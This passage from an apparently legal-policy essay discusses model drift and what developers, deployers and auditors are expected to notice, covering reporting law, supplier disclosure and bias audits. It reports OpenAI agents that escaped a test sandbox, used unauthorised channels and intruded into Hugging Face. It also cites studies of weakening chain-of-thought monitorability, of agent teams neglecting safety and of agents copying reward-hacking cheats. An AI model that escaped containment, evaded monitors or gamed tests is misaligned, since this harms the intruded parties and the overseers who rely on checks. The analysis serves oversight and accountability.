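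- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent communicating through an unauthorised channel and saw instances of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that it need not stop.
- **5 July:** Another alert followed a service outage. Staff opened a security incident, but the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the unauthorised channel or why it mattered.
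- **7 July:** Cybersecurity tests resumed.
- **11–13 July:** The models entered Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July.
- **19 July:** A security alert led OpenAI to investigate. It connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Hindsight is only a partial excuse, because the staff who answered the June alert had correctly identified what was happening. The company had actual knowledge of the activity by 27 June at the latest but did not understand the danger. An email from the team that saw the first signs in May might have made the danger clear. On Diamantis's account of corporate knowledge, the fact that this would have taken so little effort counts against the company.

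No outside investigator has determined what OpenAI should have done. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the independent researchers agreed not to examine whether the company acted appropriately on what it knew. California's attorney general has announced an investigation.

Anthropic found its own incidents by reading old records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 stored test runs. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. On 27 July Anthropic notified the affected organisations it could reach, and on 30 July it published its findings. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything.

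That search missed an incident from January, which Anthropic found in August while collecting records for an outside investigator. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious as these four.

Anthropic responded promptly once it had reason to know, starting its search two days after OpenAI's announcement. But the evidence had been in its records for up to six months, and a careful developer should not need a competitor's accident to prompt it to check tests in which models practise hacking without the usual safeguards. Anthropic accepts that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that Anthropic's wider monitoring programme had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. For most evaluations, Anthropic had only run automated reviews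 on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

A developer can also learn about its own models from people outside the company. Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter report in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that independent researchers discovered an attack by OpenAI's agents on the software service RubyGems in May. They also describe a case involving Google's Gemini, and Mission Local mentions other cases at Meta.

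### What the law requires developers to monitor and report

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. The provider must do this actively, under a written plan and in proportion to the risk. This goes further than the American duty to warn after sale, which mostly arises when new information reaches the seller.

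Article 73 also requires providers to report serious incidents to a national authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A provider must report once it establishes that its system probably caused the incident, and in any case within a fixed time of becoming aware of the incident.

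General-purpose models have separate rules. The EU's code of practice for them, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. Developers that sign it, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, commit to monitoring those models after release and reporting serious incidents. Monitoring can include user feedback, incident forms and analysis of usage logs that protects privacy.

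California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows a year later. Amendments signed this year bring the New York law closer to California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* and CIO Dive give the two states' reporting deadlines.

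| Rule | Applies from | What starts the clock | Time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems | Awareness of a serious incident | 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 for critical infrastructure |
| EU code of practice | August 2025, for signatories | Awareness that the model was involved | 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
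| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Learning that an incident occurred | 72 hours |

All four reporting deadlines start from what the developer actually knows, so a company that never looks for problems may never have to report any. Article 72 partly solves this for high-risk systems by requiring developers to look. The code's monitoring commitments do something similar for advanced models.

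None of these rules would clearly have required a report about the three product incidents. The GPT-4o update came before any of them applied. Even today, it would have to be reported only if the flattery had contributed to something like a death or serious harm to someone's health, which is possible but would be hard to establish in 15 days. The infrastructure bugs and the Claude Code changes made a product worse but caused no known harm of that kind.

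Article 72 would not have covered them either, because popularity alone does not make a general chatbot or coding tool high-risk. But if the supplier of the applicant-screening tool had built it on GPT-4o, Article 72 would have required the supplier to monitor how the tool performed after the update. The supplier would then have depended on OpenAI to disclose the update.

California's SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face incident. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law mainly covers death, injury and catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. A state official confirmed in August that the incident fell below the law's threshold. New York's law will probably have a similar gap if its definitions follow California's. The European code lists serious cybersecurity breaches, but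 it is less clear how it applies to a research model that its developer never released.

The public might not learn of a reportable incident. CalMatters (2025) notes that California's incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state's summaries don't begin until 2027. Another developer could therefore miss the kind of warning that led Anthropic to search its records.

### What if monitoring gets harder?

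Careful monitoring may soon reveal less than it does now. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In December 2026, the institute's Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

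Developers often use one model to check the reasoning that another writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models solve problems without writing their reasoning down, and how well they can control what the written reasoning shows. Both measures are imperfect, but the company concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor this way.

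The standard of care could be lower when a check catches fewer problems, because under Judge Hand's formula a developer then has less reason to pay for it. UK AISI also says that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers don't understand their limits well. A court should hesitate to blame a developer for missing something that no available method could have revealed.

But a developer that knows its monitor is getting weaker also has reason to stop relying on it. OpenAI found that a developer's choices about training and architecture affect both measures, so a developer whose choices made its system harder to monitor cannot easily argue that the drift was too hard to see. If a developer can no longer tell what an agent is doing, reasonable care may mean giving the agent fewer permissions, requiring human approval for risky steps, or delaying its release.

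Ordinary drift is much less affected, because a sycophancy test, a comparison between chips, a count of cache failures and a control group would work just as well if the model wrote down no reasoning.

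## What deployers should notice

A developer can learn from a count of cache failures that its model has changed, but only a hospital using the model to prioritize X-rays knows which patients came back a week later with pneumonia after the tool had put their scans at the bottom of the queue. The hospital, however, may not know that the model changed. If a deployer knows that its supplier replaced the model on 1 March, it can test the tool on 2 March. Otherwise it has to rely on routine checks and may spend weeks investigating the wrong causes. What a deployer should notice therefore depends partly on what its suppliers disclose.

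### What suppliers disclose

In August 2026 Abraham and Bucknall published a scorecard of nine companies that serve their own models and seven hosts, which serve models made by others. One researcher answered 29 questions about each of the nine developers, using public documents, archived web pages and ordinary customer access. The average score was 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4 per cent. Meta scored lowest, with 8, and OpenAI highest, with 23.

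The individual answers matter more to a deployer than the totals:

| What the company offers | Developers |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A public changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Documentation of how to stay on a fixed version | 5 of 9 |
| Changelog entries that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
| A public map from general names to fixed versions | 2 of 9 |
| A way to verify that the model served is the one evaluated | 0 of 9 |

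A developer can point a general name, or alias, at a new model. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in 19 months, or about one every two months. An employer that tested its tool each quarter might see the results change without knowing which release was responsible.

DeepSeek's release notes were public, and reading ten of them in 19 months is very little work. A court would probably treat a business customer as knowing that the model had changed. It is less clear that the customer should have known the new model was worse, because changelogs record launches and prices more reliably than changes in behaviour. Only three or four of the nine developers (the paper gives both figures) described changes in how an existing model behaves, so a release note is mainly a reason to test the model.

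A deployer can prevent product drift by choosing a fixed version, but only until the developer retires it. The deployer can use the retirement date to plan when to test the replacement. Choosing a fixed version doesn't prevent version drift, which Facchini probably found in an OpenAI model with a dated name.

Renting a model through a host adds another source of change. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's hosting service listed it until 10 September. Microsoft's service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own service does not. A customer who reads only the developer's announcements may therefore miss changes to the service it pays for. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it runs each model.

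Published safety evaluations are also hard to connect to the model a customer is using. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers can select dated versions, but the report doesn't identify which one OpenAI tested. Anthropic came closest to naming a fixed, evaluated version, but outsiders had no way to confirm that its servers were running it.

How precisely companies identify the versions they serve is partly their choice. The host Replicate identifies each version by a hash, a digital fingerprint also used in tamper-evident logs, so a customer can later check that it is getting the same version. Abraham and Bucknall take this as evidence that better identification is practical.

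A co-author checked the evidence behind the scorecard, but nobody else scored the companies independently. The researchers could see only public information, so a low score is not evidence of misconduct. Large customers may receive private notices that the scorecard would miss. The researchers also had only partial access to Meta's service during the study.

### Can a contract forbid testing?

A deployer that wants to test a rented model may find that its contract restricts benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall found terms that do or could restrict it at six of the nine developers. Cohere, which scored highest as a percentage of the points available to it, bans use of its service for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have broader clauses about competing products, and these clauses could plausibly cover benchmarking.

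In July 2025 Anthropic used one of these clauses, on competing products, to cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Press reports mentioned benchmarking as one of the concerns. Such a clause probably does not apply to an employer that resubmits 200 old job applications every week, because the employer, unlike OpenAI, is not building a competing model. Cohere's wording is more worrying if a court reads it literally.

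Even a valid ban on testing would be a weak excuse for failing to monitor. The rejected applicants never agreed to it, and before signing, the employer could have asked for permission to test. Its recruiters could also reread a sample of past rejections without sending the model any extra requests.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who benchmark models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. They suggest it could require non-commercial intent. An employer testing its own hiring tool might not qualify, so deployers would need a separate right to test a system on their own cases.

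### When a supplier should have to announce a change

Many rules require companies to disclose "material" or "substantial" changes without saying how large a change has to be. Abraham and Bucknall propose three more specific triggers:

- **Capability:** A change moves benchmark scores past a set threshold, significantly alters what the model refuses to do, or adds a dangerous ability. The developer would have to repeat its full evaluation.
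- **Drift:** The model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move past a threshold. The developer would have to update its documentation.
- **Component:** The developer changes something around the model, such as its system prompt, filters or routing. It would have to disclose the change within a fixed period.

The component trigger would probably help deployers most, because it doesn't depend on the developer measuring the right thing. When Anthropic told Claude Code to write shorter replies in April 2026, its tests had shown no loss of quality. A drift trigger based on those tests would have missed the problem, but a component trigger would have required an announcement. Customers could then have compared their own results from before and after 16 April.

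The drawback is that a supplier editing its system prompt every working day would send about 250 notices a year, and customers would soon ignore them, as staff ignore frequent false alarms. The other two triggers would produce fewer notices, but developers could tune their models to the test prompts while behaviour drifted on other prompts. The researchers acknowledge this risk and offer their thresholds only as illustrations.

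### Deployers under the AI Act

Article 26(5) of the EU's AI Act will require deployers to monitor high-risk systems according to the provider's instructions for use. Where relevant, they will also have to pass information to the provider for its post-market monitoring.

If a deployer has "reason to consider" that the system may present a risk even when staff use it as instructed, the deployer must inform the provider or distributor and the national authority without undue delay, and suspend use. If the deployer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authority.

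"Reason to consider" resembles the American test of "reason to know". An employer with three recruiters' complaints and a sudden jump in rejections would have to act even without proof that the tool was harming people. The general duty to monitor is closer to the shopkeeper's duty to inspect, but how much inspection it requires depends on the supplier's instructions. If the supplier recommends a quarterly comparison of rejections, an employer that never makes one clearly breaches the duty. If the supplier says only to "monitor performance", the employer can argue that almost any check was enough. Banks subject to EU financial rules on internal governance satisfy the monitoring duty by complying with those rules.

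Under Article 25, a deployer can become a provider and take on a provider's heavier duties. This happens if it:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in its assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Moving the cut-off score within the range the supplier designed probably doesn't count, but training the tool further on the employer's own past hiring decisions might well. The third route is the easiest to take by accident, since a personnel manager could do it by asking a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs.

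The employer would then need a post-market monitoring plan for a model it cannot inspect. The original provider must normally cooperate and supply the necessary information, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. An employer that ignores such a warning could have a provider's duties but no right to the information needed to carry them out.

### Colorado's new law

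Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law drops the old one's general duty of reasonable care and its annual impact assessments. The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a legal challenge by xAI could delay it.

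The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, education, housing, credit, insurance, health care and public services. A developer must notify its deployers of a "material update" within a reasonable time. This means any update that the developer "knows or reasonably should know" is likely to affect the tool's outputs or performance in a way that matters for its intended use. The definition includes changes to model parameters and default settings. Developers can give this notice through public release notes if they also tell each deployer directly that the notes are available.

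This is constructive knowledge written into a statute. If a careful supplier would have expected a new model to change the rankings, the supplier of the screening tool could not avoid the notice by declining to test the model.

The company that rents a general-purpose model to the supplier is not a developer under the law if the supplier built the model into the tool without the company's actual knowledge. The supplier may therefore receive no notice when the model changes, but it must still notify the employer of changes it should have recognised. The supplier could detect changes to the model cheaply with Chauvin and colleagues' tests.

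For at least three years, developers and deployers must keep the records needed to show compliance. Developers must include version identifiers and changelogs in those records, and deployers may include them. A rejected applicant must receive a plain description of the decision within 30 days and can ask for more details, including the tool's version number if there is one. Where commercially reasonable, the applicant can also have a trained person reconsider the decision. That person must have authority to overturn it and must not simply defer to the tool.

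The law does not expressly require deployers to monitor the tool's performance, but these reviews could give them useful evidence. Suppose the employer rejects 500 people a day and 2 per cent of them ask for a review, which makes ten reviews a day. If reviewers used to overturn one rejection in ten and now overturn one in five, the employer needs about 200 reviews from each period, or 20 days' worth, to detect the rise reliably. People who ask for reviews are not a random sample, so the figures are better for detecting change than for estimating how many rejections are wrong. An employer that carried out these reviews but never counted the results would find it hard to argue that it could not have known about the drift.

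Only the state's attorney general can enforce the notice and record-keeping rules, and must usually allow 60 days to correct a violation that can be corrected. ArentFox Schiff gives the maximum penalty as $20,000 per violation. Rejected applicants can still sue under existing discrimination law. The court would divide fault between developer and deployer according to their relative responsibility, and neither can use a contract to pass on liability for its own discriminatory acts. A developer is not liable under this part of the law for a use that it did not intend, market or contract for.

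Most of the law does not apply to hospitals or to medical devices that the FDA oversees. A hospital's X-ray tool would be exempt, but its tool for screening job applicants would not.

### Hospitals, banks and driverless cars

Three sectors with older safety rules give deployers quite different amounts to do. The table covers American rules.

| Sector | Who monitors | How often | Evidence of compliance |
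|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Mainly the device's manufacturer; hospitals report deaths and serious injuries | Before planned updates; hospitals have 10 working days to report | Change-control plan, test results, injury reports |
| Banks | The bank, including for models it buys | No fixed interval; depends on the model's importance and risk | List of models, validation and monitoring reports |
| Driverless cars | The manufacturer or operator | Serious crashes within five days, many others monthly | Crash reports and recall filings |

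**Hospitals.** A medical device manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change-control plan. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test them, and their likely risks and benefits. If the FDA approves it, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. This limits how far an update can alter the hospital's X-ray tool.

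The plan cannot cover everything that might happen at the hospital, such as a new scanner or an unusual flu season. American device law does not specify how often a hospital must check a tool's accuracy on its own patients. The hospital must report a death or serious injury once its medical staff have information reasonably suggesting that a device may have contributed. But a delayed diagnosis that the tool contributed to looks much like any other, and a doctor may never connect it with the tool.

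Deployers can learn a lot from local checks. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan reported on a sepsis predictor that the medical-records company Epic had sold to many hospitals. At their own hospital, it had missed about two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. The predictor had probably performed poorly from the start rather than drifted, but comparing its alerts with diagnoses would detect either problem. A hospital already has both sets of records, so it would have little excuse for never comparing them.

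**Banks.** From 2011, American banks followed guidance known as SR 11-7, which called for continuing monitoring and a review of each model at least once a year. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators in April, replaced it. The new guidance sets no fixed interval, and the regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It describes as good practice:

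- monitoring whether a model still works as customers, products and markets change
- comparing its predictions with what actually happened
- having independent experts challenge it, with enough influence to get it changed
- doing the same monitoring and comparison for models from outside suppliers, even if the supplier keeps the code secret

The guidance is not binding, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. A harmed customer could use the guidance as evidence of what a careful bank does, but a court would not have to accept it as the standard.

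Comparing predictions with outcomes is slow for loans, because a borrower may not default for a year or more. Like the employer, the bank never learns how the people it rejected would have done, so its staff should reread a sample of rejections.

The guidance excludes AI agents and generative AI, including chatbots, because they are changing so quickly, but a bank must still choose suitable controls for them. According to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the three regulators, the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of such systems. Another OCC document (2026) gives bank examiners a framework for assessing what it calls "Super Intelligence", with sections on performance monitoring and outside suppliers. State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of American banks, and Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports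 that their umbrella group has published questions and risk tiers for examiners. A bank that ignores drift in its chatbot because the April guidance excludes chatbots would therefore take a considerable risk.

The company that develops a driverless car system often runs the fleet too, so it knows about both the software updates and the crashes. Since 2021, an order from the US road safety regulator has required companies to report many crashes involving automated driving, whether or not the software was at fault. The deadlines in the table come from a 2025 version of that order.

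A manufacturer must also notify the regulator within five working days of determining that a safety defect exists, and then remedy it. In litigation with General Motors in the 1980s, a federal court held that the duty also arises when the manufacturer should have determined that there was a defect, so a company cannot postpone a recall indefinitely by avoiding that conclusion.

Crash reports don't capture dangerous driving that happens to hurt nobody. In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, used school bus cameras to document Waymo cars illegally passing its buses. Some of these violations occurred after Waymo had changed its software to prevent them. Waymo issued a recall that December. An operator should be able to find such cases in its own recordings, especially after the first complaint.

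The rules for cars make it harder to remain ignorant than the other two sets do, because companies must report crashes without first deciding who or what caused them. Hospitals and banks could copy this by recording every serious missed diagnosis or reversed loan decision that involved an AI tool, then looking for changes over time.

### When a team of agents behaves differently

A deployer can also cause drift even if its supplier changes nothing. Suppose the hospital uses one AI agent to maintain its software, then switches to a team of nine agents running the same model. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that such a team can make noticeably less cautious choices than a single agent.

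In one task, agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and missing a case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but they couldn't do both on the test set of 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Catching 95 per cent meant treating at least 27 patients, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445. Within the budget, the software could treat only 14 patients, so it would miss at least half the cases.

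A single agent mostly favoured safety. Teams of one manager and eight programmers caught a smaller share of cases than the single agent did, 59 percentage points lower with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 36 points lower with Claude Opus 4.7. On a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, the gap between single agent and team was only 3 points with Mythos Preview, the smallest of the five models. A deployer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or from the same team's results on a different task.

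The main explanation for the sepsis result was diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group assumes that a problem belongs to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to discover that it was missing patients, or to try to fix the problem once they had found it. After Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for those three behaviours, the single agent's estimated advantage across the models fell from 24 points to 4. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because the researchers observed the behaviours instead of assigning them at random. The link was also weaker on the news task.

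Group chats and peer review among agents did not reliably help. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to edit any file, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by an average of 26 points, but the effect was uneven for two of the models. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager, which raised the share by 32 points. Even that only partly closed the gap for one model on the news task. The study covered only Claude models.

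The agents had two conflicting goals, so a less cautious choice was not always an error. But a hospital that had approved the single agent's balance between cost and safety would have got a different balance from the team without asking for it. It should test the whole team's work before switching.

### When agents copy a cheat

Agents can also change their behaviour after seeing each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this, mostly with one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is checked. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Their instructions forbade them to write code aimed at particular tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

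Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94 per cent of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Even in the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 per cent of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

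Catching the cheats only partly solved the problem. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents that then saw these cheats in the record cheated anyway. The rejected entries still contained code that passed the test.

In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work, cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three further rounds after one planted agent began it. When honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12 per cent. In the smaller teams, 82 per cent of agents cheated when the warning came after the record had marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20 per cent when the record had no labels.

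The results varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI one, so a deployer should test the model it uses. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem within the same conversation, but all 3,055 agents in the large networks followed the rule on their second problem. Every task involved programming with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments the first cheat was planted, so the study cannot show how often this happens in real companies.

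The model's supplier would be unlikely to notice this kind of drift, because the weights and version name stay the same and testing the model in isolation would show no change. The deployer might also be misled, because only agents that cheat pass the faulty test. As cheating spreads, the pass rate rises, and a manager watching only that figure would think the team was improving.

The deployer has to look at the work itself. If 30 per cent of submissions contain a cheat, a person who reads ten chosen at random has a 97 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Vaid recommends marking code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and giving honest agents a way to warn the team before then. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but nobody tried it in these experiments.

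Both studies appeared in November 2026, so a court probably wouldn't blame a deployer this year for failing to appoint a safety lead among its agents. It could more easily blame a deployer that let agents approve each other's work for months without anyone reading a sample of it.

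## What auditors should notice

A deployer that samples its agents' work learns how they are behaving now. An auditor also samples behaviour, but other people may rely on the result for months. If an auditor tests the employer's screening tool for bias in January and the supplier replaces the model on 1 March, the employer can still show the January result to a rejected applicant in July.

### Four audited models, a year later

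The most direct evidence on how long an audit stays valid comes from Facchini's venture capital experiment. Models decided whether to invest in a start-up based on its pitch, and how much, while only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. The experiment combined 36 names, covering two genders and six origin groups, with three universities classed as elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three that were not (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). Facchini submitted each of the resulting 216 founders 25 times, so one run of one model on one pitch took 5,400 calls.

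The first round, in September 2025, covered four models. The second came a year later and the third in October 2026. Together, the three rounds included 248,400 calls to models from five providers. The table gives the elite-university premium, which is the extra money that the average founder from an elite university received.

| Model audited in September 2025 | What happened to it | Premium in 2025 | Premium in September 2026 |
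|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | Still available under the same name | €16,950 | €12,966 |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google shut it down in June 2026 | €32,141 | €21,051 (successor) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Its host withdrew it from the access route used, in May 2026 | €31,421 | €75,055 (successor) |
| Mistral Large 2411 | Mistral retired it in May 2026 | €24,084 | €19,691 (successor) |

GPT-4.1's university premium fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. The model also favoured French names over white American ones in 2025, but not a year later. Five weeks after that, the university premium was almost unchanged at 0.38.

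The fall in the premium is statistically significant if each of the 5,400 calls counts as separate evidence. But Facchini wanted results that would hold for founders with other names, and under a stricter test that treats the 36 names as the sample, the fall could be due to chance. The same test shows that the nine measured effects, taken together, changed between the two years (p = 0.005). The evidence that GPT-4.1's overall pattern of bias changed is stronger than the evidence of change in any single effect.

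An auditor who checked only the size of the investments would have reported that DeepSeek's successor was an improvement, and missed the widening gap in who got funded. The old model funded about 62 per cent of elite founders and 56 per cent of the others, while the new one funded 91 and 57 per cent. Among founders who got money, the gap between the two groups in the amount they received shrank from €30,435 to €9,403.

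### How a bias can outlast the evidence for it

The premium for elite universities was positive in all 16 runs on the original pitch. In October 2026 Facchini also tried six models on six pitches, and the premium was clear in 33 of the 36 combinations. The three exceptions all came from one OpenAI model. Facchini's explanation is that the models learned from similar records of past investment, in which an elite degree usually paid off.

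Facchini's theory of evidence anchoring starts from the contrast between a bias, which can belong to a whole class of models and persist when one model replaces another, and an audit result, which is anchored to one model on one date. A bank that rents its model cannot decide when last year's audit stops applying, because it doesn't control the model. Neither the audit report nor the model's answers will show when that has happened.

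An expired result can still be right about the direction of a bias. Someone who warned in 2025 that GPT-4.1 favoured Harvard graduates would still have been right in 2026. Its estimate of the bias's size is less dependable, which matters wherever a rule sets a threshold.

Facchini developed the theory after seeing the first two rounds, so those rounds fit it but do not test it independently. The prediction for the third round came before that round, and it held for most but not all combinations.

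One decision task is enough to show that a model's results can change while its name stays the same, but not how often this happens or how a hiring tool would drift. Even if half of all rented models gave the same results after a year, all four models in a sample of four would change one time in sixteen. For five of the six models, the premium also varied between pitches by a factor of 1.6 to 2.7, more than GPT-4.1's premium changed in a year. An auditor who tests a screening tool on applications for accountants should therefore be careful about certifying it for nurses. Facchini doesn't claim that the premium is unfair, since an elite degree may have some economic value and education is not a legally protected characteristic.

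### Notice periods and three remedies

Facchini also read the documentation and contracts of the five developers and of Together AI, which hosted the DeepSeek models. OpenAI and Mistral promise six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, Anthropic promises 60 days, and Together AI two to three weeks. Google states no period for its stable models. In the two cases where Facchini could compare promised and actual notice, OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months instead of six. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason for shortening it. None of the contracts guarantees that a model will stay the same.

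Facchini proposes three remedies:

- Auditors should test a provider's successive models as a class, not just one of them.
- Every response should carry a record of the version that produced it.
- A change of model should trigger a new audit, whatever the calendar says.

An auditor who tested a class would learn which biases to look for first, but not whether today's model passes a threshold, because the premium grew in some successors and shrank in others.

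Auditors who recorded model versions would have noticed Google's switch to a newer Gemini model in October 2026, but they would have missed the rise in one Claude model's premium from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations over five weeks, because the version name in its responses stayed the same. Facchini cannot say whether Anthropic changed something or the model varies that much between runs.

Triggered audits depend on somebody hearing about the change. Providers usually publish dates for product drift but rarely for version drift, so an organisation would also need cheap outside tests, such as those by Chauvin and colleagues, to trigger the new audit.

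### New York City's annual bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits of hiring tools. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it in July 2023. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) forbids employers to use a covered tool more than a year after its last bias audit. The rule's audit requirements do not mention a change of model. A lawyer could argue that a tool with a new model is a different, unaudited tool, but the rule does not settle the point.

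For tools that select candidates, the auditor must calculate an impact ratio for each sex, race and ethnicity category and for their combinations:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group

In one of the rule's examples, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48 per cent) and 555 of 1,181 women (47 per cent), so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.98. American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, though the city's law sets no minimum ratio.

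The law does not cover universities, but the same arithmetic shows how much a result can change in a year. For founders without an elite degree, the ratio was about 0.89 with DeepSeek's old model and 0.63 with its successor. GPT-4.1 funded every founder in both years, so its ratio was 1.00 and would have hidden the premium unless the auditor treated the amount as a score. An impact ratio would also miss the employer's original problem if the new model wrongly rejected good applicants from every group at the same rate.

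Old data can hide a recent change. Suppose an auditor receives twelve months of applications in April, and the supplier replaced the model on 1 March. Both models select half of the men. The old model selected 47.5 per cent of the women, a ratio of 0.95, and the new one selects 35 per cent, a ratio of 0.70. If applications arrive evenly, the ratio for the whole year is 0.93. The new model would have to run for more than seven months before the twelve-month ratio fell below 0.8.

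An auditor who splits the same data by month will see the 0.70 in March. With 200 men and 200 women applying each month, a gap that wide would arise by chance well under 1 per cent of the time. The rule does not require a monthly breakdown, but making one takes minutes, and a careful auditor should do it. An auditor who doesn't should arguably be treated as knowing what the breakdown would have shown.

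The city also allows auditors to combine data from several employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) objects that this obscures differences between positions and even between employers. Cen and Alur note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the rules don't specify whether the auditor should examine only the tool or the whole hiring decision.

The law has shown little sign of working well so far. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for published audits over about 18 months and found 116, in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. The others did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other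 conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions.

The published audits had faults that a careful auditor could have noticed. In 83 per cent of them, some applicants' sex or race was missing. Some audits used invented applicants whose scores came from a random number generator. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 counterparts for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of those appeared to reuse data from the same period. Without version numbers, the researchers could not tell whether a tool had changed between audits. Some employers and auditors also posted the new audit in place of the old one, which removed the baseline needed to detect drift.

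Still, 53 per cent of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8, so they did reveal disparities. The law does not require an employer to act on them.

Enforcement has been weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that New York State's Comptroller examined the city's enforcement up to June 2025 and called it ineffective. DCWP had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Three quarters of the staff's test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the department. DCWP has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, so employers may take the law more seriously.

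### What an auditor is liable for missing

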